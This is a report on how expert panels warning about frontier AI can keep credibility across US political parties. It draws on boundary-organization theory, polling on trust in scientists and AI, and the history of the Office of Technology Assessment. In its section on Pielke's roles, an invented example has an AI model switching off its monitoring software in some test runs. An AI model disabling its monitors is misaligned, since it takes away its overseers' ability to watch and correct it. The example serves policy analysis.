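# How expert warnings about AI risk can keep credibility across political parties

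## Boundary organizations and the conditions for trusted advice

Governments take technical advice from academies, standing committees, international panels and agencies with their own scientists. Some of these bodies have recently begun to advise on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Their advice includes warnings, for instance that a model could help someone build a weapon or could act outside its operators' control. In the United States, a law usually needs votes from both parties and then has to outlast the next election, so a warning that only one side believes may not lead to lasting law. Since the 1980s, scholars have studied how scientific advice survives political conflict, mostly in environmental and health policy. Much of their work concerns the *boundary organization*, a body between science and politics that involves both, employs staff who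 mediate, and answers to each side.

A warning about AI almost always implies a loss for somebody. A company has to delay a product, taxpayers have to fund inspectors, or a country loses ground to a rival. The people who would lose out can dispute the evidence, but calling the experts partisan is quicker and requires no expertise.

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) met this problem in the 1970s and 1980s, as its findings about chemicals became grounds for very expensive rules. In *Science, Politics, and the Renegotiation of Expertise at EPA*, the science-policy scholar Sheila Jasanoff (1992) described how opponents attacked those findings. When the agency announced that a substance caused cancer, they showed how many choices the claim depended on, such as which animal studies to count and how to extrapolate from rats to people. They then attributed those choices to a bias toward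 regulation. The charge was hard to answer because the EPA did have to make such choices, and it had no neutral rule for extrapolating from rats to people. AI evaluators now have a similar problem, since there is no neutral rule for inferring how a model will behave in the world from how it behaves in a test.

### Three meanings of "trusted"

Suppose 80% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans believe panel A, while 55% of each party believe panel B. If the parties are the same size, more people believe panel A overall, 60% against 55%. But panel B has more *cross-partisan credibility*, meaning that supporters of opposing parties believe it to a similar degree, because it has no partisan gap and panel A has a gap of 40 points. Which panel is better depends on the purpose. Panel A might get more people to follow health advice at home, while panel B is probably better for supporting a law that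 both parties will have to accept.

Influence on policy is different from credibility across parties. A governing party can act on advice that the opposition despises, and a report can go unused even when everyone respects it. Cash, Clark and colleagues (2002), in *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries*, give the example of the Global Biodiversity Assessment, a large scientific review intended for the governments in the UN biodiversity convention. Those governments largely ignored it because they had little interest in the questions its authors had chosen.

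### Boundary work

Philosophers have long looked for the property that separates science from everything else. Karl Popper proposed falsifiability, the principle that a theory is scientific only if some observation could refute it. In *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, the sociologist Thomas Gieryn (1983) instead studied how scientists separate science from politics and other non-science in practice, when money or authority depends on it. He called this effort *boundary work*.

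Gieryn's best-known example is John Tyndall, who lectured at the Royal Institution in Victorian London and wanted public support for science. Tyndall described science differently depending on which rival he was distinguishing it from. He presented it as empirical, useful fact when the rivals were the clergy, who were still leading national prayers to end cattle plague and cholera, and as pure theory when they were engineers, whose steam engines seemed to owe little to laboratories. Gieryn does not accuse him of bad faith, since science is both.

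A case closer to AI policy dates from 1982, when officials in the Reagan administration wanted to restrict open scientific communication because they feared that the Soviet military was benefiting from it. A panel of the US National Academy of Sciences replied that university research was basic knowledge, had contributed very little to Soviet strength, and should stay free of restrictions. In the same report, the panel argued that American technological leadership rested on this research and hinted that Washington was underfunding it. The panel thus separated basic from applied science less sharply when it wanted funding than when it opposed controls.

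Gieryn expects boundary work when a profession is moving into territory that others claim, when it wants to shut out rivals as amateurs or pseudoscientists, and when it wants to protect its autonomy by blaming others. AI experts who advise governments could easily be doing all three at once. A researcher who tells a Senate committee "this is just the science" is doing boundary work, and so is the opponent who answers that the researcher is an activist. A panel therefore gains little by declaring itself neutral. Outsiders, including those who dislike its findings, need their own reason to accept where it draws the line between science and activism.

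### Guston's argument for answering to both sides

In *Between Politics and Science*, the political scientist David Guston (2000) tried to explain where such reasons could come from. He starts from principal-agent theory, an economic account of delegation in which a principal needs an agent to do a task it cannot do itself, and the agent knows far more about the task. This often leads to two problems. In *adverse selection*, the principal picks the wrong agent because it cannot judge the candidates. In *moral hazard*, the agent, once hired, drifts toward its own goals and the principal cannot see it happening. Legislators who commission advice on AI face both problems, and partisan suspicion fits them rather well, since it concerns whether somebody picked the experts from the other camp and whom the experts are working for now.

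The usual remedies for bad delegation are incentives and monitoring. Guston proposed giving these tools to politicians and scientists at the same time. *Report of the Workshop on Boundary Organizations in Environmental Policy and Science* (Guston, Clark and colleagues, 2000) sets out what a body needs to qualify as a boundary organization.

A boundary organization has to create opportunities to make and use *boundary objects*, things that members of two communities can each use for their own purposes without agreeing on what they are for. For example, researchers can use a patent to prove priority, while politicians can use it as evidence that research money produces something. A common test suite for AI models might work similarly, with developers using it to find faults and legislators using it to compare companies. The organization also has to involve participants from both science and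 politics, along with professionals who mediate between them, and it has to be separately accountable to each side.

The third condition, that the organization answer to both sides, matters most. It is counterintuitive because isolating scientists seems the obvious way to protect them from politics. An isolated body has few allies. Politicians have not shaped its questions or checked its work, and they get nothing from it that they would miss, so they lose nothing by attacking an unwelcome finding. When a body answers to two sides, either can punish a drift toward the other by withholding money, appointments or cooperation. The staff therefore have good reason to settle disputes internally before releasing anything, and each side gets products it wants and would lose if the body collapsed. Guston and colleagues concede that politics will sometimes intrude on the science and that the slope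 is slippery, but they argue that a boundary organization "does not slide down either slope because it is tethered to both".

The workshop's cases show what a tether can look like. In American farm counties, the state agricultural college employs an extension agent to bring its research to farmers, but an elected county committee helps set the agent's priorities and can recommend hiring or firing. The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution from vehicles, received equal funding from the EPA and the car industry, about $3 million each. The two sponsors approved appointments to its board and then left the board to run the institute. The board's first chairman was Archibald Cox, the former Watergate special prosecutor. The institute published each investigator's report in the same volume as a review committee's critique of it.

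The evidence for all this is weaker than the argument. Guston and colleagues call their claim a hypothesis and their workshop a "plausibility probe", and they picked cases that already looked like boundary organizations. Later research supports parts of the hypothesis. In *Boundary Work for Sustainable Development*, Clark, Tomich and colleagues found that participation, accountability and boundary objects mattered especially in a group of international agricultural programs, though that setting is quite different from a fight over AI regulation.

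The theory also doesn't fully account for partisan disputes, because it describes a boundary between science and politics, and these disputes take place within politics. A body could answer faithfully to scientists and to a government department and still seem to the opposition to serve the government's interests. Guston and colleagues address this problem by analogy with the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress under a governing board of Democrats and Republicans. They argue that having to satisfy both parties pushed the office toward neutrality. If they are right, an advisory body needs to be accountable to each party to be credible across parties. Even that offers limited protection, since Congress abolished the office in 1995, by their account mainly to make a show of saving money.

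### Credibility, salience and legitimacy

Cash and colleagues approached the same question from the audience's side and found that people need to see three qualities in advice before they use it. *Credibility* means they believe the advice is technically sound, *salience* means they find it relevant to their decision, and *legitimacy* means they think its authors produced it fairly, with due respect for different interests and views. Each audience judges these for itself, so the same report can seem credible to officials in a state capital but worthless to the farmers it concerns.

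Few people can check technical work themselves. According to Cash and colleagues, they judge its credibility "by proxy," based on who took part, which organization stands behind the work, and whether the process seems to have let interests decide the result. Party loyalty probably affects these judgments, because a voter who could not assess an evaluation of an AI model can still see who signed it.

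The three criteria have thresholds. A very high score on two of them does not make up for failing the third, so the usefulness of a piece of advice behaves more like the lowest of the three scores than like their average. And raising one can lower another:

- Bringing officials in early makes the questions more relevant, and it can make the answers look political.
- Isolating the scientists protects the look of the science, and they may then answer questions nobody has.
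- Keeping sceptics and unorthodox experts out can protect credibility among specialists while costing legitimacy with everyone who shares the sceptics' doubts.

The Health Effects Institute illustrates the trade-off between the first two criteria. In 1993 the National Academy of Sciences reviewed it and found that its research was high quality but lacked relevance and timeliness. For a panel on AI, the third trade-off may do the most harm. Leaving out researchers who think the risks are overblown would make meetings quicker, but the panel would lose the readers it most needs to persuade.

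The criteria can also improve together. In southwest Nebraska, farmers, state managers and federal hydrologists built a shared model of a shrinking aquifer. The farmers' questions made the model more relevant, local data made it more accurate, and the farmers' participation made the process look fair. Cash and colleagues contrast this with several water districts in Texas, where managers were ready to limit pumping but had no close ties to university or state scientists, and so had nothing to convince their constituents with. Working in stages can help too. The organizers of the US National Assessment of climate change first gathered regional interest groups to set the agenda, then moved to more selective expert analysis.

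Cash and colleagues say they have no formula for the balance. Their cases concern water, crops, fisheries and weather forecasts, where audiences were divided mostly by geography or occupation. Partisans may be harder to win over by including them in the process, because a party's leaders can tell supporters what to think of a report before any of them have seen it.

### How advisers negotiate the border

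A common recommendation in the 1980s was to strictly separate risk assessment from decisions about what to do. Some people wanted a "science court", in which scientists would hear opposing experts and rule on the facts. Jasanoff (1993) compared four American cases in *Procedural Choices in Regulatory Science* and found that the stricter, more court-like procedures did worse.

The smoothest case concerned sulfites, preservatives that had caused severe and sometimes fatal reactions in sensitive people. An outside panel working for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) drafted a report that favoured warning labels. After a public meeting with consumer groups, the food industry and other scientists, the panel instead advised banning sulfites in some foods, notably fresh produce on salad bars. The FDA followed the advice and met no serious opposition. For the sweetener aspartame, the agency tried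 something close to a science court. Three scientist-judges questioned expert witnesses and concluded that the product needed more testing for brain tumours. The FDA overrode them and approved certain uses.

The EPA's two reviews of its ozone standard allow a rough before-and-after comparison of how the agency worked with its scientific advisers. In the late 1970s, its advisory panel criticized the evidence, and the agency turned to a friendlier committee and was sued as a result. In the next review, EPA staff met the advisers repeatedly and let them discuss questions the agency had previously reserved for itself as policy, including what counts as an "adverse health effect". The advisers eventually supported the agency's disputed method of assessing risk. Jasanoff notes that the method had improved in the meantime, so the friendlier procedure cannot fully explain their support.

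The case that went worst involved Alar, a chemical that apple growers used. EPA staff wanted it off the market because they considered it a probable cause of cancer. The agency's scientific panel, acting as a judge, rejected all the animal studies, and the EPA asked the manufacturer for new ones. The new studies apparently confirmed the danger, but by then environmentalists suspected the panel of siding with industry. The public put more faith in an environmental group's assessment, even though it relied partly on the studies the panel had rejected.

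Four cases that Jasanoff chose herself cannot settle much, but they fit the main idea of her book *The Fifth Branch*. As she summarizes it in *Expertise and Regulatory Science*, advisers and officials set the border between science and policy as they give and take advice, not in advance. She still wants scientists to keep an institutionally separate role, largely for its symbolic value, and she is wary of openly political expert groups. The scientific community vigorously rejected a proposal to give industry and environmental groups seats on the EPA's Science Advisory Board. It worked better for the agency to informally choose experts with a range of scientific and philosophical positions.

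For AI, this suggests balancing the parties on a governing board and including a range of opinion on the expert panel, without designating any scientist's seat as Republican or Democratic. The weakness of this informal arrangement is that it depends on the integrity of whoever makes the appointments, and that person may change with the administration.

### Pielke's four roles, and one finding in three wordings

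Roger Pielke Jr., a political scientist, sorts advisers by how they affect the range of choices. The *pure scientist* publishes and stays out of policy. The *science arbiter* answers decision-makers' factual questions without saying what they should prefer. The *issue advocate* narrows the choice by arguing for one option. The *honest broker* lays out the options and their consequences, a role Pielke describes as "an effort to expand (or at least clarify) the scope of choice" (quoted in *Devaluing Science*, The New Atlantis).

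Pielke regards all four roles as legitimate. He objects to *stealth issue advocacy*, in which someone poses as a pure scientist or an arbiter while steering toward a favoured policy. *Can Science Policy Advice Be Disinterested?*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that he has accused the IPCC, the UN's climate science panel, of doing this. In *Making sense of science in policy and politics*, Pielke also argues that a single person can hardly act as arbiter or honest broker on a heated subject, since experts differ on what the science shows and everyone has biases. That is an argument for giving these roles to committees with a mix of views.

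An invented example shows how the roles differ on the page. Imagine that testers give an AI model, M, 200 tasks on a computer where separate software watches what it does. Their panel could publish any of these:

- **A bare finding.** In 12 of 200 runs, M switched off the software that monitored it.
- **A conditional.** If a company gives M the same access in 10,000 tasks a day, and if the test rate carries over, then M will switch off its monitor about 600 times a day. If a rule requires companies to run the monitor on a machine that M cannot reach, then the number falls to near zero and each task costs about 5% more.
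- **A recommendation.** Congress should forbid the release of M until independent testers find a rate below 1 in 1,000.

Even the bare finding involves value judgments. Someone chose to test whether M switches off the monitor rather than how many hours it saves a nurse, and someone decided whether a two-second interruption counts as switching off, a decision like defining an "adverse health effect". Reporting that M switched off the monitor in 12 of 200 runs also leaves a different impression from reporting that it left the monitor alone in 188. Still, a Democrat and a Republican can check the claim against the same log.

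The conditional puts the doubtful assumption (that behaviour in tests carries over to real use) after the word "if", where anyone can attack it without attacking the panel. Values enter through the choice of options and consequences. This version includes one rule and one cost but omits legal liability, voluntary standards and the effect on foreign competition, so a reader who cares about those has a fair complaint. A conditional with only one option comes close to a disguised recommendation, but including several makes it honest brokering, or what the IPCC calls *policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive*. It then describes evidence and the consequences of options without recommending any.

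Besides the test results, the recommendation includes a tolerable failure rate, a decision about who pays, and the view that a federal ban is the right tool. Two people could accept every number in the test and still disagree about each of these judgments.

Single words can also conceal political judgments. Jasanoff's article on the EPA quotes critics who complained that words like "conservative", "prudent" and "significant" did this in a federal document on cancer risk. "Safe", "dangerous capability" and "adequate safeguards" could do the same in a report on AI. Scientists also need some stubbornness to keep to the conditional form when testifying. According to a scholar writing for Rorotoko, members of Congress first invoke a scientist's objectivity at hearings and then try to lure the scientist into an explicit policy recommendation.

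### Hidden values and the bias toward waiting

Critics of this restrained style say that neutral wording conceals values that are still there. *From Honest Brokers to Thoughtful Partisans?*, an essay from the Society for Social Studies of Science (4S), argues that all analysis serves some constituency. It prefers political scientist Charles Lindblom's "thoughtful partisan", who admits to a side and tries to help solve the common problem. A reviewer in *American Scientist* had a related doubt and thought "guided democracy" was a better name for the view of politics behind the honest broker. People who already resent experts might well agree with that description.

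The other complaint is that restraint favours inaction. Jasanoff observes in her comparison of the four cases that sceptics can almost always say more research would help, and that those who benefit from delay will say so. The Breakthrough Institute's *What Role for Experts in the Climate Debate?* asks whether scientists who believe that inaction endangers society are morally obliged to promote the policies that seem to follow from their findings. A researcher who expects AI to cause a disaster within a few years will find this question pressing.

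The complaint about hidden values is the easier one to answer, because Gieryn and Jasanoff also think that advice cannot be free of values. The case for a boundary organization is that people with opposed values can find and contest each other's assumptions before publication, and that any assumption they cannot settle is stated in the text as a condition of the conclusions.

Part of the reply on inaction is that doing nothing is also an option, and an honest broker has to state its consequences. In the example, having no rule leads to 600 switch-offs a day. Scientists can also hand the decision about how much proof to require back to policymakers, because it is a political choice. American law did this for the EPA. In 1976 a federal appeals court held that the Clean Air Act let the agency regulate without certainty of harm and did not limit it "to 95% certainties". An independent panel can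 then confirm that the evidence meets ordinary scientific standards, which somewhat weakens the call for more research. Jasanoff thinks outside review is particularly useful at this point. In the Alar case, the panel's demand for better studies had in effect become the decision.

This works only if somebody does decide. If a legislature receives careful if-then statements and does nothing, the panel has kept its credibility but the danger is unchanged. Members can still campaign as individuals while the panel keeps to its wording. None of these theorists measured how well the public distinguishes the members' campaigning from the panel's advice.

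## What American partisans think of scientists and of AI risk

Any American panel on AI will address people who already have opinions about scientists and, increasingly, about AI. Republicans trust scientists much less than Democrats do, but as late as 2025 they worried about AI just as much.

### Confidence in scientists

In October 2025, the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organization, asked 5,111 American adults how much confidence they had in scientists to act in the public's best interests. Kennedy and Kikuchi (2026), in *Do Americans Think the Country Is Losing or Gaining Ground in Science?*, reported that 90% of Democrats and 65% of Republicans, including independents who lean toward each party, had at least a fair amount of confidence. The margin of error was about 2.5 points for each party, too small to explain the 25-point gap.

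Most of the gap between the parties is recent. In January 2019, 82% of Republicans had at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists, about nine points below Democrats. The Republican figure was 85% in April 2020, then fell 22 points by December 2021, while public health rules became a partisan dispute. It has stayed between 61% and 66% since then. The Democratic figure has stayed between 86% and 91% throughout.

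Republicans' 65% rating of scientists is still well above the ratings the public as a whole gives business leaders (37%) and elected officials (27%). But only 13% of Republicans have "a great deal" of confidence in scientists, compared with 44% of Democrats. Among Democrats, 56% of college graduates have this much confidence, compared with 37% of everyone else. Education makes little difference among Republicans (15% and 13%), so a panel can't count on educated Republicans as a base of support.

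Republicans' doubts about scientists are mostly about motives. *Public Trust in Scientists and Views on Their Role in Policymaking* (Tyson and Kennedy, 2024) reports an October 2024 survey of 9,593 adults. In it, 87% of Republicans and 92% of Democrats considered research scientists intelligent, but only 52% of Republicans considered them honest, compared with 80% of Democrats. Most Republicans also thought that scientists feel superior to others (61%) and that scientists' judgments are as likely to be biased as anyone else's (62%).

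Bhatti and Wald (2026), in *There is not one public*, sorted 927 Americans into five groups, from enthusiasts to the "estranged", by how credible each person found scientists on two environmental health problems. Every group rated scientists' competence above their integrity and goodwill. Putting more distinguished experts on an AI panel would therefore probably do little for Republican trust. Publishing how the panel chose its members, who paid them and which objections they heard would probably help more.

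Tyson and Kennedy also asked whether scientists should take an active role in policy debates about scientific issues, or establish the facts and stay out. In 2024, 67% of Democrats and 35% of Republicans favored an active role, down from 73% and 43% in January 2019. The partisan gap was already 30 points in 2019, when four in five Republicans still had confidence in scientists, and it had grown only to 32 by 2024. Many Republicans seem to have wanted scientists out of policy debates well before the pandemic.

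This favours being policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive, at least with Republicans. It may disappoint Democrats, 61% of whom think scientists have too little influence on policy. Stated preferences also only weakly predict how people react when a scientist actually takes sides, so that reaction needs to be tested in experiments.

### How the gap arose over fifty years

The longest record comes from the General Social Survey, a national survey that began in 1972. Respondents rate how much confidence they have in the people running various institutions, including the scientific community. *Rapidly diverging public trust in science in the United States* (Milkoreit and Smith, 2024) reports that between 40% and 50% of Americans have expressed "a great deal" of confidence in the scientific community throughout that period. Confidence in most other American institutions has held up less well.

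Although overall confidence held steady, the parties switched places. In the 1970s, Republicans were slightly more likely than Democrats to have a great deal of confidence in scientists, according to a Harvard Kennedy School summary. They stayed ahead until about 2000 and fell behind around 2008, according to *The Strange New Politics of Science* in Issues in Science and Technology.

Schulman, Druckman and colleagues (2026), in *Continuity and Change in Trust in Scientists in the United States*, attribute the reversal largely to people changing parties. For half a century, women, Black Americans, rural residents, religious people, people without degrees and the working class have trusted scientists less than their counterparts have. Those gaps have hardly changed, but some of these groups have shifted toward the Republicans, most clearly people without degrees and religious people.

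A change in who belongs to each party can by itself open a gap in trust in scientists, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose 40% of churchgoers and 60% of everyone else trust scientists, and nobody changes their mind. If churchgoers make up half of each party, 50% of each party trusts scientists. If churchgoers come to make up 80% of one party and 20% of the other, trust falls to 44% in the first party and rises to 56% in the second, a gap of 12 points.

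But this kind of sorting takes decades, and Republicans lost their 22 points in twenty months. Milkoreit and Smith also found evidence that opinions themselves changed. Even after they grouped people by ideology and adjusted for gender, ethnicity and education, the gap doubled between 2016 and 2022. The estimated chance of having a great deal of confidence in science fell from 37% to 30% for a conservative and rose from 52% to 60% for a liberal, after a peak of 72% in 2021. So slightly more than half of the widening came from liberals trusting science more.

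Hyde (2026), in *Political polarization of trust in science*, argues from findings like these that ideology biases both sides, with liberals trusting science more than it deserves and conservatives less. Hyde proposes teaching people how science works, including how it fails, but admits that there is little evidence yet for this model. If it is right, an AI panel shouldn't treat the Democrats' 90% as the target for everyone.

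Science isn't the only institution to have split this way. Druckman, Brocheux and colleagues (2026), in *Public opinion trends in American society*, found that fifty years ago the parties differed mainly in their confidence in labor and business, whereas now they also differ over education, organized religion and many other institutions. The gap over scientists is now the largest, the political scientist James Druckman said in a lecture described in the Institute for Social Research's *States of Distrust*. An advisory panel won't reverse a change that large, but it can at most avoid making its own position worse.

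Schulman and colleagues report that Democrats think the partisan gap in trust in scientists is more than twice its real size, because they vastly underestimate how much Republicans trust scientists. Experts who make the same mistake may give up on Republican readers who would have listened.

In the lecture, Druckman also presented an experiment in which people chose between hypothetical scientists offering vaccination advice. They preferred scientists who resembled them in race, gender, religiosity, class, and whether they lived in the country or the city. Together these matches counted for as much as additional years of scientific experience. Druckman acknowledges that changing the scientific workforce would take decades, but organizers can choose the members of a small panel in months, and they could include religious and rural experts without asking anyone how they vote. It is unknown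 whether the effect carries over from one scientist's advice to a committee's report.

### How people rate AI scientists

General trust in scientists might not extend to the people who work on AI. Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center and their colleagues have a scale for comparing fields, which they call Factors Assessing Science's Self-Presentation. Respondents rate scientists in a field on 13 items, each from 1 to 5, and the researchers group the items into five factors:

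- **Credibility** covers whether the scientists are competent, trustworthy and share the respondent's values.
- **Prudence** includes whether their work has unintended consequences.
- **Unbiasedness** covers whether they are biased in their own area and can overcome it.
- **Self-correction** covers whether they catch mistakes, take responsibility and prevent fraud.
- **Benefit** covers whether the work helps the country and the respondent.

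Walter, Ophir and colleagues (2025), in *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*, used the scale to compare AI science with science in general and climate science. In February 2025, the average liberal rated science in general 0.85 points higher than the average conservative did. The gap was 0.28 points for AI science and 1.32 points for climate science, which the researchers measured in November 2023. Ideology accounted for 31% of the variation in ratings for climate science, 17% for science in general and 2% for AI science.

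AI scientists nevertheless got the worst ratings of the three. They averaged 2.97 for trustworthiness, against 3.56 for scientists in general, and their lowest rating by far was for unintended consequences (2.33 against 2.85). The difference in competence ratings was smaller (3.65 against 3.91). Overall ratings of AI scientists did not change significantly between 2024 and 2025, although many more people were using AI.

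AI scientists have more credibility across parties than climate scientists do. Liberals and conservatives differ little in how much they trust AI scientists, but neither group trusts them very much. An expert body on AI would therefore have to earn trust from everyone, which is hard, but it wouldn't have to win back a side that had already rejected it.

AI may still become politicized. The ideological gap for AI has narrowed from 0.48 points in 2024, and since the overall rating barely moved, conservatives probably became more trusting and liberals less so. If these shifts continued, a gap would eventually open with conservatives as the more trusting group. Walter and colleagues describe AI as not politicized *yet*. They took their last measurement in the first weeks of the second Trump administration, and they divided people by ideology, which is similar to party but not identical.

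The survey also did not separate the engineers who build AI models from the researchers who warn about them, so it is unclear whom respondents pictured as "AI scientists." The poor rating for unintended consequences suggests that many pictured the builders. Someone who distrusts AI scientists because the technology seems dangerous might welcome an expert who agrees, or might see that expert as another insider. For a panel that issues warnings, the lack of a distinction between the two groups is probably the survey's biggest gap.

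### Worry about AI itself

Republicans and Democrats gave almost identical answers in June 2025 when Pew Research Center asked whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both (*Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*). The parties also differed little in October 2025, when a University of Wisconsin–Madison team asked 2,519 adults how risky AI would be for society (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026, *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*).

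In the Wisconsin report's summary, 84.2% of Republicans expect AI to be at least somewhat beneficial for society, but the responses in its party table add up to 75.6%. The higher number is the same as the Republican figure for *risk*, so somebody probably copied it into the wrong place. The figures below come from the party tables.

Other questions do divide the parties. Tech Brew's *Republicans and Democrats agree on one thing* gives Pew's March 2025 results on whether people trust the United States to regulate AI effectively. In late September 2026, the AP-NORC Center, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research institute at the University of Chicago, asked 2,140 adults about the pace of AI development, and Labow (2026) reported the answers in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*.

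| View | Democrats | Republicans | Date and source |
|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 51% | 50% | June 2025, Pew Research Center |
| AI is very or extremely risky for society | 48.7% | 47.0% | October 2025, Eom and colleagues |
| Supports federal funding for AI research | 54.3% | 44.6% | October 2025, Eom and colleagues |
| Trusts the US to regulate AI effectively | 36% | 54% | March 2025, Tech Brew |
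| AI is developing too quickly | 76% | 54% | September 2026, Labow |

The first and last rows report answers to different questions, so the parties' agreement in 2025 and the 22-point gap in the autumn of 2026 don't show that they moved apart. A Republican may be more concerned than excited about AI and still think its pace is about right, because China isn't slowing down.

Different pollsters can also find different levels of confidence in scientists, even with very similar wording. The Survey Center on American Life (2023) found confidence among 56% of Republicans and 82% of Democrats in May 2023, while Pew found 61% and 86% that October. Druckman and colleagues warn that when a survey changes how it finds its respondents, nobody can tell whether a new result reflects a change in opinion or in the sample.

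Pew's surveys give a better trend because they repeat one question in the same way. In 2021 and 2023, Republicans were about 15 points more likely than Democrats to be mainly concerned about AI, according to Tech Brew. Democratic concern then rose from 46% in 2023 to 51% in 2025, according to Mahoning Matters. The parties were equally concerned in 2025, so Republican concern must have fallen by roughly ten points. That equality may have been temporary, since Democratic concern was rising while Republican concern fell. Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* puts the figure for all adults at 52% in June 2026, up from 50% the year before. The total can stay this flat while the parties move apart, as the history of trust in scientists shows.

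Partisan opinion of the institutions around AI has clearly shifted. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* reports that in February 2026 Democrats were more sceptical than Republicans of the government's ability to regulate AI, reversing the earlier pattern. The two parties viewed AI companies roughly the same in 2024, but two years later Republicans viewed them more favourably, according to the annual Axios Harris poll on corporate reputations (The Washington Times, 2026). Both changes came after an administration that favours rapid AI development took office. Partisan opinion of an expert panel could well shift in the same way if the panel sits inside a government department or depends on companies for its money.

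Democrats and Republicans still share several priorities for AI policy. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults said that keeping AI under human control should be a high priority for the government, with similar shares in both parties. The parties also gave similar answers on protecting workers and promoting innovation, but they differed more on environmental harm and competition with other countries.

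Fear of extreme outcomes is common too. In a September 2026 CBS poll, most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people, and said they would rather slow AI development than stop it (CBS News, *Will AI harm humans?*). In a Politico poll from the same month, 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. But respondents split over whether to slow down if that meant falling behind other countries (Goddard, 2026, *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*). Trump's voters in particular wanted to keep the lead.

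This suggests that a panel can expect fairly broad agreement across the parties when it warns about losing control of AI. It can't expect the same agreement if it calls for a slowdown, because that also requires a judgment about how much of a lead over China to give up for safety.

### The split in Congress

Members of Congress already divide along party lines on AI. A 2026 database by Anusha Mathur of NOTUS, a Washington news organization, classifies them as generally positive toward AI, generally critical, or mixed, based on their public statements and the AI bills they had proposed. Nearly 70% of Republicans were positive, and nearly 60% of Democrats were critical. In each party, fewer than 15% took the other party's usual position.

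Mathur calls the method inherently subjective. The database's stated total is 256 members, fewer than half of Congress, but its party counts (134 Democrats, 118 Republicans and three independents) add up to 255. It leaves out members who had said little about AI, and they may well have weaker views than those it includes.

Mathur also emailed every member to check their classification. Ten gave interviews and 38 sent statements. Anxious Democratic staffers objected that "critical" was an oversimplification, and Mathur moved about a dozen Democrats out of that category. The only Republican office to ask for a change wanted its member listed as *very* positive. The results therefore partly reflect how members wish to appear, and the first version of the database showed a wider split between the parties.

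A bigger problem for this report is that the categories mix different attitudes. Mathur usually counted a member as critical for sponsoring safeguards and as positive for proposing deregulation, such as easier permits for AI infrastructure. Someone who wants more data centres may still take a warning about AI-designed weapons seriously. Members' votes also don't always match these categories. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a plan from House Republicans to block most state regulation of AI for ten years, and the House voted 409 to 2 for a law against publishing intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones.

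Voters often take their position on an unfamiliar issue from a *party cue*, a signal from their party's leaders about where their side stands. Republican voters who worry about AI currently hear mostly optimism from their own representatives. They could follow those representatives or pressure them, as voters in both parties have begun to do over local data centres. Representative Seth Magaziner, a Rhode Island Democrat, told Mathur that much of the cooperation he saw when he arrived in Congress in 2023 had "ground to a halt".

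## The Office of Technology Assessment, 1972 to 1995

In the 1960s, members of Congress complained that they had to judge new technologies on the word of the people who wanted to build them. Senator Edward Bartlett said in 1963 that committees relied too often on the scientists who would spend the money, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*. The president had scientific advisers, and Congress wanted its own. The Technology Assessment Act of 1972 created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) to give Congress early, unbiased information about the possible good and bad effects of technologies. The office produced about 750 reports and other papers before Congress closed it in 1995. The OTA is probably the closest American precedent for a body that would warn Congress about AI.

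### A board split between the parties

The Act put the office under a board of six senators and six representatives, with three from each party in each chamber. The chair alternated between the House and the Senate. The board appointed the director for a six-year term and could dismiss the director sooner. The director sat on the board but could not vote. The board needed a majority to make a recommendation, so neither party's six members could make one without at least one vote from the other party.

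According to an earlier history by the Congressional Research Service, the sponsors' 1967 bill would have filled all five board seats with members of the public, and their 1970 bill would have given the public seven of 13 seats. The final Act gave the public no board seats and instead put ten members of the public on an advisory council, which reviewed the office's work only when the board asked.

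Only committee chairs, the board, or the director after consulting the board could start a study. A chair could act alone or on behalf of the committee's senior minority member or a majority of the committee. Because chairs come from the majority party, these rules favored that party. Democrats controlled the House from the office's founding until 1995, and the Senate for all but six of those years. Republicans had half the votes on the board but probably much less than half the influence over what the office studied.

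### From a question to a report

A study of the electric power industry in the 1980s shows how the office worked. Nuclear plants had run far over budget, the country was short of transmission lines, and Congress was considering letting more companies compete to supply power. Most utilities warned John Dingell, who chaired the House committee responsible for energy, that the industry would fall apart, but a handful wanted more competition. Peter Blair, who ran the office's energy program, recalls in Statecraft's *How to Assess the Future's Technologies* that committees informally urged the office to start work on the problem early. The formal question became whether the system would fall apart if Congress deregulated it.

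A full assessment usually began with staff and outside contractors deciding what to study. The office relied heavily on organized interest groups taking part, so an advisory panel included people with opposed stakes in the subject. Contractors supplied much of the technical analysis, but the office's own staff of about 140 took over writing the reports because congressional staff had struggled with the technical language of the early ones. Outside experts reviewed the draft, and the report then went to the committees and normally to the public. The process could take 18 months or more. Staff also prepared one-page "Senator-sized summaries".

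In its power study, the office concluded that opening the industry to more competition was technically feasible if Congress proceeded carefully, but it left Congress to decide whether to do so. The office had made policy recommendations in its first assessment, and Blair says it came to see this as a mistake. Afterwards it set out options and their likely consequences. According to Bunk's *Tech Policy Could Be Smarter and Less Partisan*, members on opposite sides of an issue could use the same report to make their case.

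The office's staff remained useful after a report came out. When Congress was debating the Clean Air Act in the late 1980s, committee members from both parties could ask them whether a provision in a bill would affect a given state. This gave each party a practical reason to keep the office.

The office's close attention to what committees wanted made it harder to warn them about anything else. Its second director, Russell Peterson, drew up a list of priorities so that the office could spend more time on problems Congress had not yet noticed. Many board members also chaired committees and saw the list as competing with their own requests. Kunkle (1995), in *New Challenge or the Past Revisited?*, concludes that tight congressional control made the office more of an information service than an early-warning system. A similar body for AI could have trouble studying a danger that no committee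 chair had asked about.

### Bimber's theory of neutrality

The political scientist Bruce Bimber, in *The Politics of Expertise in Congress*, attributes the office's restraint to the structure of Congress. An expert with a single boss, such as a president's adviser, has good reason to be loyal, because that boss decides whether the expert keeps the job. The office served many committees in two chambers, under a board drawn from both parties. Taking a side would have pleased some members and given others a reason to cut its budget. Bimber calls the office's response a "strategy of neutrality". It could work even if the staff held political opinions, as long as showing them would hurt the office.

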